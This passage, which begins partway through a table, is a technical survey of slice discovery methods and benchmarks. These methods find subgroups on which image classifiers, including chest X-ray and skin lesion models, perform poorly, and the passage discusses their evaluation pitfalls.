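| Patients | Images with cables, worst cluster | Images with cables, best cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Without atelectasis | 95% | 10% |
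| With atelectasis | 50% | 99% |

One would expect this if the model treats cables as a sign of disease, but it is only an association and is weaker evidence than the balanced test for drains.

Recorded attributes can be misleading in mammography too, because they are related to one another. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* accounted for breast density, race and age together. Architectural distortion, a visible disturbance in the breast tissue's structure, still raised the risk that the model would miss an abnormality, while race and density were not significantly associated with misses.

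### Slice discovery on a large chest X-ray dataset

Developers of medical AI often report little even about ordinary subgroups. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, cite a review of devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration in which fewer than 19% came with information on age subgroups and fewer than 4% with information on race or ethnicity. To study how much a developer would miss even with good records, they trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, using an expanded version of CheXpert with 223,228 images and unusually rich metadata. They then used a simplified version of Domino to sort the images into 15 groups, based on the model's predictions and embeddings from CLIP, a network trained on ordinary images and captions.

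Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the discovered groups, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by metadata. Bissoto and colleagues formed the groups on one set of images, measured performance on another, and corrected for multiple tests, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

The comparison still favors the discovered groups, because the algorithm uses the model's predictions to form them. The worst group consisted largely of images that the model had classified as positive. In this group, the model detected 98% of the enlarged hearts but correctly cleared only 2% of the patients without one. Any group selected for positive predictions will show a similar pattern. This group was also the only one whose AUC differed significantly from the AUC for the remaining images. Grouping images with similar scores can itself lower the AUC, because the scores then differ too little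 to rank the images well.

Another poorly performing group, with 76% accuracy, was more informative. Many of its images showed pacemakers. Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model to reduce its error on the worst-performing group, using membership of this group as the only extra label. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on patients with and without the condition, rose from 70.0% to 73.2% on images with pacemakers. However, only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the sampling error is about as large as the improvement.

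Metadata could not explain all the groups. Two groups both contained many support devices, such as tubes, but the share of enlarged hearts that the model detected was 24 percentage points higher in one than in the other, and nothing in the records explained the difference. Bissoto and colleagues recommend that experts examine such groups and that hospitals refer the patients in them for human review.

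Switching from CLIP embeddings to those of BiomedCLIP, which was trained on biomedical images and text, changed the groups. Four of the 15 were now linked to lung disease, compared with none before, and one consisted of older patients, but the link to body weight seen with CLIP disappeared. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* groups images by their spatial frequencies instead of embeddings.

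In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) added hospital tags and bright vertical lines to X-rays, making both marks more common in patients with enlarged hearts. Without information about either mark, their method for finding subgroups produced groups whose differences in accuracy matched the true ones. On real skin images, it found a group of 738 that the model classified with only 5% accuracy. All but 17 were benign, so nearly all the errors were false alarms.

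Planted failures are harder to find when they don't involve an easily visible added mark. In *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026) trained chest X-ray models with three kinds of planted failure. They scored Domino-style clustering by the share of a group's top ten images that belonged to the planted subgroup. The baseline was the planted subgroup's share of all the model's errors, without clustering.

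| Planted failure | No clustering | Images only | Images and metadata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation with support devices | 47% | 57% | 64% |
| Too few side-view images | 30% | 62% | 76% |
| Wrong labels on front-view images | 67% | 67% | 69% |

Clustering gave almost no benefit when wrong labels caused the problem. The largest gain from metadata is less impressive than it looks, because the metadata recorded which view each image showed. In each run, Liu and colleagues reported the best of up to five groups, using the known answer to pick it, which a real auditor could not do.

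### Predicting the missing metadata

CAPRA, the method that *Beyond Metadata* introduced in July 2026, replaces missing metadata with predictions. Developers choose attributes such as age, sex, image quality and camera type, and train models to predict them from the image. CAPRA uses a small set of images with real metadata to check how reliable the predictions are, and adjusts its probabilities accordingly. It then gives most weight to attributes that it can predict well and on which the diagnostic model's performance varies most. Doctors can understand the resulting groups more easily than numbered clusters because each group has a name, such as an age range.

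On retinal photographs, CAPRA's groups agreed with the attribute most closely tied to failure 83.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for groups based on image features alone. On CheXpert, CAPRA did slightly worse than image features, at 70.5% against 72.2%. The most important attribute was age for retinal images, with an 18-point gap in performance, and position on the body for skin lesions, with a 50-point gap.

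*Beyond Metadata* also used the predicted groups to train fairer models. Adding them to five existing training methods on three datasets raised accuracy on the worst-performing group in 14 of 15 comparisons. The exception was the strongest method on CheXpert, whose worst-group accuracy fell from 77.7% to 74.5%. On the retinal images, real metadata for 2% to 5% of the data was enough to achieve most of the improvement in calibration.

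CAPRA can fill in a missing value, but only for an attribute someone has thought to list. On CheXpert, the list covered sex, age and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, but not chest drains.

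## Clustering representations to find unrecorded groups, 2020–2025

Clustering can find groups without a list of attributes. Most slice discovery methods that use it follow the same recipe:

1. Run held-out examples through a network, either the target model or a separate one, and keep their embeddings.
2. Compress each embedding, which may contain hundreds of numbers, into a shorter one that is easier to cluster.
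3. Group examples whose embeddings lie close together.
4. Rank the groups by how badly the model does on them, and show the worst to a person.

The methods differ mainly in which network supplies the embeddings and in whether the clustering takes the model's errors into account.

### Retraining on the worst cluster

Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, gave a reason to expect that a model's features will reveal the subgroups it handles badly. A classifier's prediction depends only on its features, so if two subgroups of a class had the same distribution of features, the model would be equally accurate on both. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the features differ, and the larger the gap, the easier the subgroups are to separate.

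The GEORGE method first trains an ordinary classifier and clusters its features separately within each class. It compresses the features with UMAP, a technique designed to keep neighboring examples close together. Standard clustering algorithms such as k-means often missed small clusters, which were frequently the rare subgroups on which the classifier performed poorly. GEORGE therefore divides the data into more clusters than seem necessary and filters out the spurious ones.

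GEORGE then trains a new classifier with group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), the method that Sagawa and colleagues built their bird dataset to test. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all examples. Group DRO minimizes the average loss of whichever group is doing worst:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{g}\; \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here θ is the model's parameters, *g* is a group and *n*<sub>g</sub> is the number of examples in it. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.1 on 95% of the examples and 2.0 on the other 5%, while model B has losses of 0.25 and 0.5 on the same two groups. Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, which is 0.20 for A and 0.26 for B, so it favors A. Group DRO favors B because it minimizes the loss on the worst group, which is 2.0 for A and 0.5 for B.

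Group DRO requires a group label for each training example, and GEORGE uses its clusters as substitutes for those labels. On the bird images, this raised worst-group accuracy from 63.3% to 76.2%. On CelebA, where the task was to recognize blond hair, it rose from 40.3% to 53.7%, but group DRO with the true groups reached 89.3%. Across four datasets, GEORGE reduced the worst group's error rate by an average of 22%, compared with 51% for group DRO with the true groups.

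The clusters explain much of the shortfall on CelebA, where the worst group is blond men. In every run, one cluster contained at least 88% of the blond men, but they could make up as little as 14% of that cluster. Most of the extra weight in training therefore went to blond women, whom the model already classified well. When Sohoni and colleagues clustered embeddings from BiT, a separate network trained on a very large image collection, blond men made up at least 93% of the best cluster, and worst-group accuracy reached 87.3%. But BiT did worse than the classifier's own features on the other datasets, so an auditor cannot rely on one embedding for every dataset.

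Impure clusters also make a model look better than it is. The ordinary CelebA classifier was 95.7% accurate overall and 56.7% accurate on its worst cluster, so the audit would flag a problem. But the classifier was only 40.3% accurate on blond men.

On photographs of skin lesions, GEORGE didn't improve the worst group's results, and neither did group DRO with the true groups. Group DRO can help when a model does poorly on a subgroup because the subgroup is rare, but not when the subgroup is inherently hard to classify. The clusters were still informative. Nearly half of the benign images contained a colored patch, which made them easy to recognize. In 70% of runs, the clustering also separated out a group of benign lesions without patches, at least 77% of which had needed a biopsy to diagnose. The classifier's AUC was 0.957 overall but 0.875 for lesions that needed a biopsy, so a clinic that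 set its threshold from the overall figure would miss more cancers among the difficult cases than it expected.

### Searching for one region of high loss

Clustering the whole dataset can split a failing group across several clusters. D'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021), in *The Spotlight*, search instead for a single region of the representation where the model's average loss is high. Each example receives a weight that depends on its distance from the center of the region, μ:

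$$k_i = \max\!\big(1 - \tau\,\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\; 0\big)$$

The number τ controls the width of the region. With τ = 0.25, an example at the center has a weight of 1, an example at distance 1 has a weight of 0.75, and everything at distance 2 or more has a weight of 0. The algorithm then moves and resizes the region to find

$$\max_{\mu,\tau}\; \frac{\sum_i k_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S$$

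where ℓ<sub>i</sub> is the model's loss on example *i*. Without the minimum size *S*, the region could shrink to the single worst example. D'Eon and colleagues tried sizes from 0.1% to 10% of the data. Small regions were too selective to show a pattern and large ones took in too much, so they settled on 2% for images and 5% for other data. To find another region, the algorithm lowers the losses of examples it has already covered and searches again.

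Spotlight was tested on a model that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were nearly all mislabelled, such as a four-star review that called a CD a waste of money. The first region Spotlight found contained reviews in Spanish, which the model consistently classified as negative because it had been trained only on English. Spotlight requires the errors in a region to lie close together, and this filtered out the scattered labelling mistakes. On photographs of faces, Spotlight's regions included side views, young children and faces in shadow, while GEORGE's clusters each mixed several of these kinds of photograph.

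The evidence for Spotlight is mostly d'Eon and colleagues' own inspection of the groups, and they found the results for chest X-rays and a question-answering dataset ambiguous. They also warn that it can reveal a systematic error but cannot prove that a model has none.

Spotlight may have particular trouble with a model that relies on a shortcut. If a bird classifier mostly represents backgrounds, waterbirds on land lie among the far more numerous landbirds on land, which the model gets right, so the average loss in that region is low. GEORGE avoids this problem because it clusters each class separately, and the background distinguishes waterbirds on land from other waterbirds.

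### Clustering errors along with embeddings

Domino, the method of Eyuboglu and colleagues, divides up the whole dataset, as GEORGE does, but also uses the true labels and the model's predictions. Simply adding the loss to each embedding often failed, probably because one extra number has little influence among hundreds. Domino instead fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example comes from one of several groups. Each group has its own normal distribution of embeddings *z*, its own mix of true labels *y* and its own mix of predictions *ŷ*. The algorithm looks for the groups that make the observed data most probable, by maximizing

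$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{j=1}^{k} P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

where *S*<sub>j</sub> means that the example belongs to group *j*. It alternates between estimating how likely each example is to belong to each group and updating the groups to fit those estimates.

Domino fits 25 groups and returns the ones whose labels and predictions differ most. If 90% of a group's X-rays show a collapsed lung but the model predicts a collapsed lung in only 20%, the difference is 0.7 for "collapsed" and 0.7 for "not collapsed", or 1.4 in total. Because Domino models labels and predictions separately, it can also distinguish false alarms from missed cases, which Spotlight cannot do from the loss alone.

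The weight γ sets how much labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. For a simple example, take X-rays that all show a collapsed lung, and let the embedding be a single number. Group A is centered at 0 and group B at 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, and they are equally common. The model detects 90% of the cases in A and 10% of those in B. The label is the same for every image, so only the embedding and the prediction affect which group an image joins. A little algebra gives the embedding value above which an image is more likely to belong to B:

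| γ | Images the model missed | Images the model got right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | −0.1 | 2.1 |
| 10 | −10.0 | 12.0 |

With γ = 0, each image joins the nearer group, and the model's errors have no effect. With γ = 1, a missed image at 0.5 joins B although it looks slightly more like A. With γ = 10, almost every missed image joins B whatever it looks like. Group B then has a very high error rate, but its members may have nothing else in common.

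The example exaggerates the effect of a large γ, because Domino normally works with embeddings of 128 numbers, each of which adds evidence about which group an image belongs to. Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10, and they advise lowering it when the groups look incoherent and raising it when the model does not perform poorly on them.

An extreme version of Domino would just sort examples by label and prediction. This crude method beat Domino on natural images when the planted problem was a spurious correlation, but Domino did much better on rare and mislabelled groups. Across all 1,235 tests, Domino identified 36% of the planted groups.

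For photographs, Domino takes its embeddings from CLIP, which places images and text in the same space. Domino therefore needs only the target model's predictions, not its internal features. In tests on trained classifiers, Domino found the planted group much more often with CLIP embeddings than with the classifier's own features. The difference was far smaller for spurious correlations, which is consistent with the k-means results on chest drains.

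Domino also uses the shared space to suggest a name for each group. It averages the embeddings of the group's images, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. For waterbirds on land, subtracting the average waterbird would leave mostly the background, and the best match might be "a photo of a forest". Without the subtraction, the phrase would probably just name the class. The phrases come from a list prepared in advance, such as the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia or a collection of radiologists' reports.

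### Counting neighbors instead of measuring distance to a center

GEORGE, Spotlight and Domino have no direct measure of coherence to optimize. Spotlight and Domino instead favor groups whose members lie close to a central point, but a coherent group may not be compact. For example, photographs of a street taken from dusk to midnight might form a long, curved chain in which each image resembles the next but the ends are far from the center.

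Yu and colleagues found that spread around a center can be misleading in practice. In CelebA, the embeddings of blond men had a variance of 39.6, compared with 36.2 for all blond people, although blond men are the more specific group. They proposed manifold compactness as an alternative. A manifold, in this context, is the curved surface on which the data approximately lies, and a network of links between neighboring examples traces its shape. For a group *S*, the measure is

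$$MC(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i,j \in S} q_{ij}$$

where *q*<sub>ij</sub> is 1 if *j* is among the ten nearest neighbors of *i*, and 0 otherwise. The result is the average number of a member's ten nearest neighbors that also belong to the group. On the groups of CelebA images that Yu and colleagues compared, it always rose as the groups became more specific.

Their algorithm, MCSD, looks for a group with both a high loss and many internal links. It gives each example a weight *w*<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1 and maximizes

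$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i\,w_j\,q_{ij}$$

with a limit on the total weight, so that the group stays small. Suppose the group can have three members. Three unrelated images with losses of 3 score 9. Three images with losses of 2 that are all neighbors of one another have six links, because each link counts in both directions, and score 6 + 6λ. The algorithm prefers the related images once λ exceeds 0.5.

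Yu and colleagues tested MCSD on 886 tasks with planted groups. Depending on the kind of failure, 47% to 61% of the ten images MCSD ranked highest belonged to the planted group, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino. These results are better evidence for MCSD than its higher compactness scores, because it optimizes compactness directly. MCSD was slower, taking 171 seconds on about 17,000 images, while Domino took 26. Because it uses only the loss, it also works for tasks other than classification. In street scenes, for example, it found that a detector did poorly on pedestrians at night.

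They also tested whether knowing the group helps fix the model. For CelebA classifiers, MCSD pointed to blond men and to women in old-fashioned photographs. Adding such images to the training data raised worst-group accuracy from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random images raised it to 42.4%. The experiment supports collecting data for a known weak group, but any method that identified the same groups would have produced the same improvement.

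### Methods from 2026

*AIA²* (2026) clusters embeddings and the model's outputs together, as Domino does, but it finds groups by linking nearest neighbors in a graph and looking for densely connected communities. The groups can therefore differ greatly in size, and they change as the model trains.

In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that Domino's group names come from a separate network and may not describe why the target model fails. They use a concept bottleneck model, which predicts recognizable concepts such as "red" or "medium size" and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. CB-SLICE clusters only the model's errors, using the predicted concepts. To explain a group, it changes one concept at a time and measures how much each change affects which group an example belongs to.

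In one case, the model mistook landbirds for waterbirds after wrongly predicting that they were medium-sized. About 94% of the medium-sized birds in the dataset were waterbirds. The background could not fully explain these errors, because the model correctly classified about 80% of landbirds over water. In other groups, the model predicted every concept correctly but had rarely seen that combination of concepts, which suggests collecting more examples of it.

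On four datasets with known failures, 78% to 100% of CB-SLICE's top ten examples belonged to the matching group, compared with 41% to 86% for Domino on the same models. But the model had learned its concepts from labels, and those concepts included the attributes that defined the failures, such as the background in the bird images. The results therefore provide little evidence that CB-SLICE can find subgroups nobody has recorded, and Konforti and colleagues acknowledge that incomplete concepts may make the method less effective.

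### When data cannot identify the spurious feature

Finding a group with many errors does not establish that the model has learned the wrong feature. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, give an example in which no algorithm could tell from the data alone. Each image shows a digit, 0 or 1, in one of two colors. The label matches the digit's shape in 75% of images and its color in 85%. Two different processes could have produced this data:

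- Shape determines the label, with 25% random errors. Color follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other.
- Color determines the label, with 15% random errors. Shape follows the label, matching it 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

Mixing the halves gives exactly the same data for both processes. Shape and color both match the label in 63.75% of images, only shape does in 11.25%, only color in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm that sees only images and labels must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Lin and colleagues proved more generally that whenever spurious features help to predict the label, a different process with different causal features could have produced the same data.

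This affects how an auditor should interpret a discovered group. A model that relies on color will fail on images where only shape matches the label, and a slice discovery method may well find those images. If shape determines the label, the model has learned a shortcut, but if color does, the images are mislabeled and the model's predictions are correct. People know from outside the dataset that the labels on the bird images refer to the bird and not the background.

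Lin and colleagues trained models on both versions and tested them on images where the spurious feature matched the label only 10% of the time:

| Training method | Accuracy when shape is the cause | Accuracy when color is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| LfF | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM, told which half each image came from | 66.4% | 84.7% |

LfF and EIIL both use an initial model's behavior to decide what to correct, assuming that the model relies mainly on the spurious feature. If it doesn't, the correction can do harm, as EIIL's 17.8% result shows. HRM assumes that spurious features vary more between clusters than causal ones do. IRM (invariant risk minimization) needs neither assumption, because it is given the division of the data and can look for a feature whose relationship with the label is the same in both halves.

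Usually nobody has recorded that division, but there may be other information about each example, such as when or where someone took a photograph. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses this auxiliary information, *Z*, to divide the data. It needs two conditions:

$$H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(Z)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$$

$$H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(Z)) \ge C > 0$$

Here *H* measures the uncertainty about the label *Y* that remains once the listed variables are known, *X*<sub>v</sub> is the causal features, *X*<sub>s</sub> is any one spurious feature, and ρ(*Z*) is a way of dividing the data using *Z*. The first condition requires that no such division adds information about the label once the causal features are known. The second requires that, for each spurious feature, some division changes how well the feature predicts the label. If shape is the cause and the two halves come from different years,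 the year meets both conditions, because shape matches the label 75% of the time in each year, while color matches it 80% of the time in one year and 90% in the other.

Lin and colleagues proved that, under further technical assumptions, ZIN finds the causal features if both conditions hold and can fail if either does not. The proof does not cover neural networks that learn arbitrary features from raw images. The first condition rules out using GEORGE's clusters as *Z*, because each cluster contains examples of only one class and so reveals the label.

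ZIN also worked on real photographs when it had enough auxiliary information. In a version of CelebA where smiling was correlated with gender, Lin and colleagues gave ZIN other recorded attributes, such as youth and eyeglasses, but not gender. Its lowest accuracy across the test conditions was 47.6% with one attribute, no better than ordinary training, but rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven. IRM, which was given gender, reached 75.0%.

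More information does not always make ZIN more accurate. When it identified vegetation from satellite data on a new continent, ZIN was 66.1% accurate using location and 62.5% accurate using climate. Lin and colleagues say accuracy was lower with climate because climate itself helps to predict vegetation, which violates the first condition.

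## Tests of whether the discovered groups are real, 2022–2026

A slice discovery method returns groups even when the model has no systematic weakness, so researchers have to check whether the groups are real. A high error rate is not enough evidence, and researchers who look through the images for a common feature may see the pattern they hope for. Most tests since 2022 have therefore deliberately created a group on which the model performs poorly and measured whether the method finds it.

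### The Domino benchmark

Eyuboglu and colleagues built the first large test of this kind to evaluate Domino, their mixture-model method. Each of its 1,235 settings consists of a labelled dataset, a model trained on it, and a known group on which the model is at least 10 percentage points less accurate. They defined the groups using attributes recorded in ImageNet, CelebA, a chest X-ray collection and a set of brain-activity recordings, and hid those attributes from the methods.

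| Kind of group | How they planted it | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | The group makes up only 1–10% of its class | 202 |
| Correlated | The label is correlated with another attribute, and the group contains the examples where the two disagree | 706 |
| Mislabelled | 1–30% of the group's labels are wrong | 327 |

Each method ranks the members of a discovered group by how strongly they belong to it. Precision at ten is the share of the ten highest-ranked members that are in the planted group. If a method returns several groups, only the best match counts. Eyuboglu and colleagues treat a planted group as found when precision exceeds a set threshold.

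Domino found 36% of the groups. Eyuboglu and colleagues report that earlier methods found at most 23%, but elsewhere they say Domino was 12 points better, which implies 24%. The difference may be due to rounding. On natural images, Domino's top-ranked description was the planted group's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of group.

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of settings, because 57% of them involve correlated groups. On natural images, simply sorting examples by label and prediction found these groups better than Domino did. If a model relies on the background, many of its errors are images where the background and the label disagree, so the errors contain much of the planted group even before they are sorted. A fair test therefore has to report the group's share of all errors as a baseline. Liu and colleagues did this in their chest X-ray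 tests, where only three of the seven kinds of embedding they tried beat the baseline on mislabelled groups.

A trained model may also have weaknesses that the researcher didn't plant. Suppose a researcher plants a weakness on photographs taken at night, but the model also fails on blurred ones. A method that returns the blurred photographs has found a real failure, yet it scores zero. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore made another 1,603 settings with simulated models, which draw their predictions at random. On natural images, a simulated model is right 40% of the time inside the planted group and 75% of the time outside it. Since the errors outside the group are random, there is probably no other coherent weak group.

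Scores were often higher with simulated models, partly for this reason and partly because the planted gaps were larger. But simulated models can't replace trained ones, because they have no internal features and so can't test the common approach of clustering examples by the features a classifier has learned. Real errors are also rarely spread so evenly.

Precision at ten covers only the top ten images in a discovered group. Konforti and colleagues also measured what share of the whole discovered group belonged to the planted one. When they ran Domino on an ordinary bird classifier, the figures were 53% for the top ten and 5% for the whole group, so an auditor who looked further down the list would have seen mostly irrelevant images. Their own method, CB-SLICE, scored 70% to 76% on the whole-group measure, although it has an advantage because it groups only the model's errors.

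Planted groups are limited to attributes that somebody recorded. Yu and colleagues argue that scoring against such groups may miss failure patterns that the metadata does not capture. Their manifold compactness measure needs no metadata, but a tightly linked group may still mean nothing to a person.

### Synthetic images with known blind spots

To count false alarms, a tester needs to know all of a model's weaknesses. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) makes this possible with SpotCheck, which generates simple pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text. The objects vary in size, color and texture, and the model predicts whether each picture contains a square. A blind spot is a set of pictures that share a combination of features, such as having both a square and a circle. Every training picture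 in a blind spot has the wrong label, so the model learns to misclassify those pictures.

Plumb and colleagues generated 100 dataset-model pairs, each with one to three planted blind spots. The models were about 99% accurate outside the blind spots and almost always wrong inside them, so they probably had no other weaknesses.

The scoring is stricter than precision at ten. A discovered group counts as part of a blind spot if at least 80% of its images belong there, and a blind spot counts as found if such groups together cover at least 80% of it. Suppose a blind spot contains 100 images, and the method returns one group of 50 images, 45 of them from the blind spot, and another of 40, with 38 from the blind spot. If the groups do not overlap, they cover 83 of the 100 images, so the blind spot counts as found even though the method split it in two.

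Plumb and colleagues also introduced a method of their own, PlaneSpot:

1. Take the classifier's internal features for all test images of one class.
2. Compress them to two dimensions.
3. Add the classifier's confidence in the correct class as a third dimension.
4. Cluster the images with a mixture model.
5. Rank each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors.

PlaneSpot found 88% of the blind spots, compared with 79% for Spotlight, 64% for Domino and 43% for Barlow, a method based on decision trees. Only 2% to 9% of the groups that the methods returned were false discoveries. However, the tested models made very few mistakes outside their blind spots, so there were few other errors for the methods to group together wrongly. The false discovery rate also excludes every case in which a method found no blind spot.

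Because Plumb and colleagues varied the features of the test independently, they could measure what made discovery harder:

- **More blind spots.** All four methods found a smaller share when a model had more of them, often because they merged several into one group. Most earlier tests, including the Domino benchmark, had planted only one weakness per model.
- **More specific blind spots.** A blind spot defined by seven features contains fewer images than one defined by five. Every method except Spotlight found fewer of these.
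- **The kind of feature.** All the methods had trouble with blind spots that depended on the position of the square. Methods that used a separate network's embeddings were more sensitive to the kind of feature than those that used the classifier's own.
- **The method's settings.** Two settings of Spotlight did equally well on average but differed in which blind spots they found. An auditor who does not know the answer has no obvious way to choose between them.

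Plumb and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labeled objects. In one case the model had to detect animals, and the planted blind spots were zebras and elephants with people. Planting blind spots is harder in real photographs, and only 65 of the 90 models learned all the intended ones. The models probably also had unknown blind spots, so the researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate.

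The methods found far fewer blind spots than in the synthetic pictures, even with both thresholds lowered from 80% to 50%. The table below also includes results from Yu and colleagues, who later ran three of the methods and their own, MCSD, on 886 settings from the Domino benchmark.

| Method | Blind spots found, synthetic pictures | Blind spots found, photographs | Precision at ten, Domino benchmark (correlated / rare / mislabelled) |
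|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% | 26% / 18% / 29% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% | 32% / 29% / 43% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% | 36% / 53% / 52% |
| Barlow | 43% | 9% | not tested |
| MCSD | not tested | not tested | 47% / 61% / 61% |

The ranking changes from one test to another. PlaneSpot is best on the first two and worst on the Domino benchmark. One possible reason is that a SpotCheck blind spot is a near-total failure, which should show up clearly in the classifier's confidence, while the Domino benchmark requires only a 10-point gap. Domino did better than Spotlight on photographs partly because it uses embeddings from CLIP, which was trained on photographs and not on drawings of squares. The best method in each test was also the one its testers designed. These scores are therefore a weak guide for an auditor choosing a method for a new dataset.

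### The incomplete-group error

A discovered group can be coherent and have a high error rate but still be misleading. Suppose a test set contains 200 photographs of dogs on snow, and the model recognizes the dog in 180 of them. Its accuracy is 90%, the same as for dogs in general. A slice discovery method looks for errors, so it may put the 20 failures into one group, where the model's accuracy is 0%. An auditor who sees that every photograph in the group shows a dog on snow and concludes that the model fails on dogs on snow has made an incomplete-group error, because the description fits all 200 photographs but the group contains only the 20 that the model got wrong.

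The failures may have a narrower cause. Perhaps 25 of the 200 dogs are white, and the model misses 18 of them but only 2 of the other 175. Its accuracy is 28% on white dogs on snow and about 99% on other dogs on snow. An auditor can find this out only by looking at the photographs the model got right as well as the ones it got wrong.

Methods that use the model's errors to form groups are especially prone to this mistake. Fresh data may not solve the problem, because a method that again uses the model's predictions to assign images to groups will again select failures. An auditor can avoid this by writing down a description of the group, gathering images that match it without using the model's predictions, and measuring accuracy on those images. If the auditor in the example checked 40 randomly chosen dogs on snow, the model would get about 36 right, and the supposed weakness would disappear.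 A language model can gather the images, as in Yang and colleagues' SemSlicer, which labels a whole dataset according to a stated criterion.

Benchmarks with planted groups reveal little about this error. The model is weak on the whole planted group, so a method that returns only the model's failures from that group still gets a perfect score.

### What people conclude from a discovered group

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether discovered groups lead people to correct conclusions. They trained a model to recognize objects in COCO photographs, without planting any weaknesses. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four groups from Domino, four from PlaneSpot and, for comparison, four sets of randomly chosen misclassified photographs, for a total of 60 groups.

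The participants were 15 computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. Each student saw 12 groups without knowing where the groups came from, and three students saw each group. For every group, the student looked at the top 20 photographs, described in words where the model seemed to do badly, and marked which photographs fitted the description.

Johnson and colleagues then checked the descriptions. They used CLIP to rank photographs of the object by how well they matched a description, and selected up to 40 that actually matched. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was at least 20 points lower than on a general sample of photographs of the object. They found at least 15 matching photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions.

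| Source of the photographs | Correct descriptions | Average number of the 20 photographs that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant, but PlaneSpot's was not. The result for Domino is more convincing than most in this field because all four researchers had also worked on PlaneSpot, the rival method. Looking through random errors was still of some use, since people who did that were right about a third of the time.

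The exact percentages are less certain. Three people described each group, so their answers were not independent, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the reported standard errors of 7 to 8 points. The general sample for each object consisted of the 100 photographs that best matched a phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". These may be unusually clear pictures on which the model does well, which would make all three percentages too high. This would affect the comparison between methods less, because the same standard applied to all three. The check also excluded 44 descriptions with too few matching photographs, so it provides little evidence about very rare groups.

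How coherent a group looked did not predict whether its description was correct. Among the descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions of Domino and PlaneSpot groups. This would be expected if incomplete-group errors are common, because people can accurately describe the photographs they see and still be wrong about the rest of the group.

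Participants also disagreed about how to describe the groups. All three gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups, such as one they all described as broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the groups, all three descriptions were different. An audit that relies on one person's description of each group could therefore reach quite different conclusions with a different person. Several participants wanted more photographs to check their descriptions.

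### Benchmarks with vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text as input, so it can check whether a photograph matches a written description. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, used this ability to search for failures in object detection, the task of locating each object in a scene. The method first prompts a language model to suggest what might make the task difficult. A vision-language model also describes parts of a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring patterns into further hypotheses, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person".

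The vision-language model scores every object from 0 to 1 on how well it matches each hypothesis. GH-ESD keeps the hypothesis if errors become more common as the match gets stronger. This reduces the risk of an incomplete-group error because the check includes objects that the detector handled correctly. However, GH-ESD judges each hypothesis by the steepest trend in any part of the ranking, and some parts may contain as few as five objects. Searching so many parts will produce some steep trends by chance. Zhang and colleagues got nearly the same results with a rank-correlation test and a correction for multiple tests, which suggests that chance trends were not a serious problem on their data.

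They also built a benchmark, GESD, from about 12,000 photographs of everyday scenes, roads and faces. Three experienced researchers studied the errors of four object detectors and a segmentation model (which marks an object's exact outline), and defined 21 weak groups for each task. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching individual errors to the groups. Unlike those in the earlier benchmarks, these failures arose naturally.

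GH-ESD's precision at ten on the detection groups was 73%, followed by HiBug2's at 63%. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) uses a multimodal model to label every image with attributes such as lighting or background, then searches for combinations with high error rates, much as SliceLine searches recorded attributes. Chen and colleagues argue that clustering often produces incoherent groups because embeddings such as CLIP's mix many attributes. FACTS, which exaggerates a model's reliance on shortcuts before clustering the images, scored 28% on GESD. That comparison puts FACTS at a disadvantage, because it works on whole images and Zhang and colleagues had to adapt it to a task about individual objects.

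When both used the same language model, GH-ESD and HiBug2 scored nearly the same on the top five examples (78% and 77%), but GH-ESD scored higher on the top twenty (66% versus 52%).

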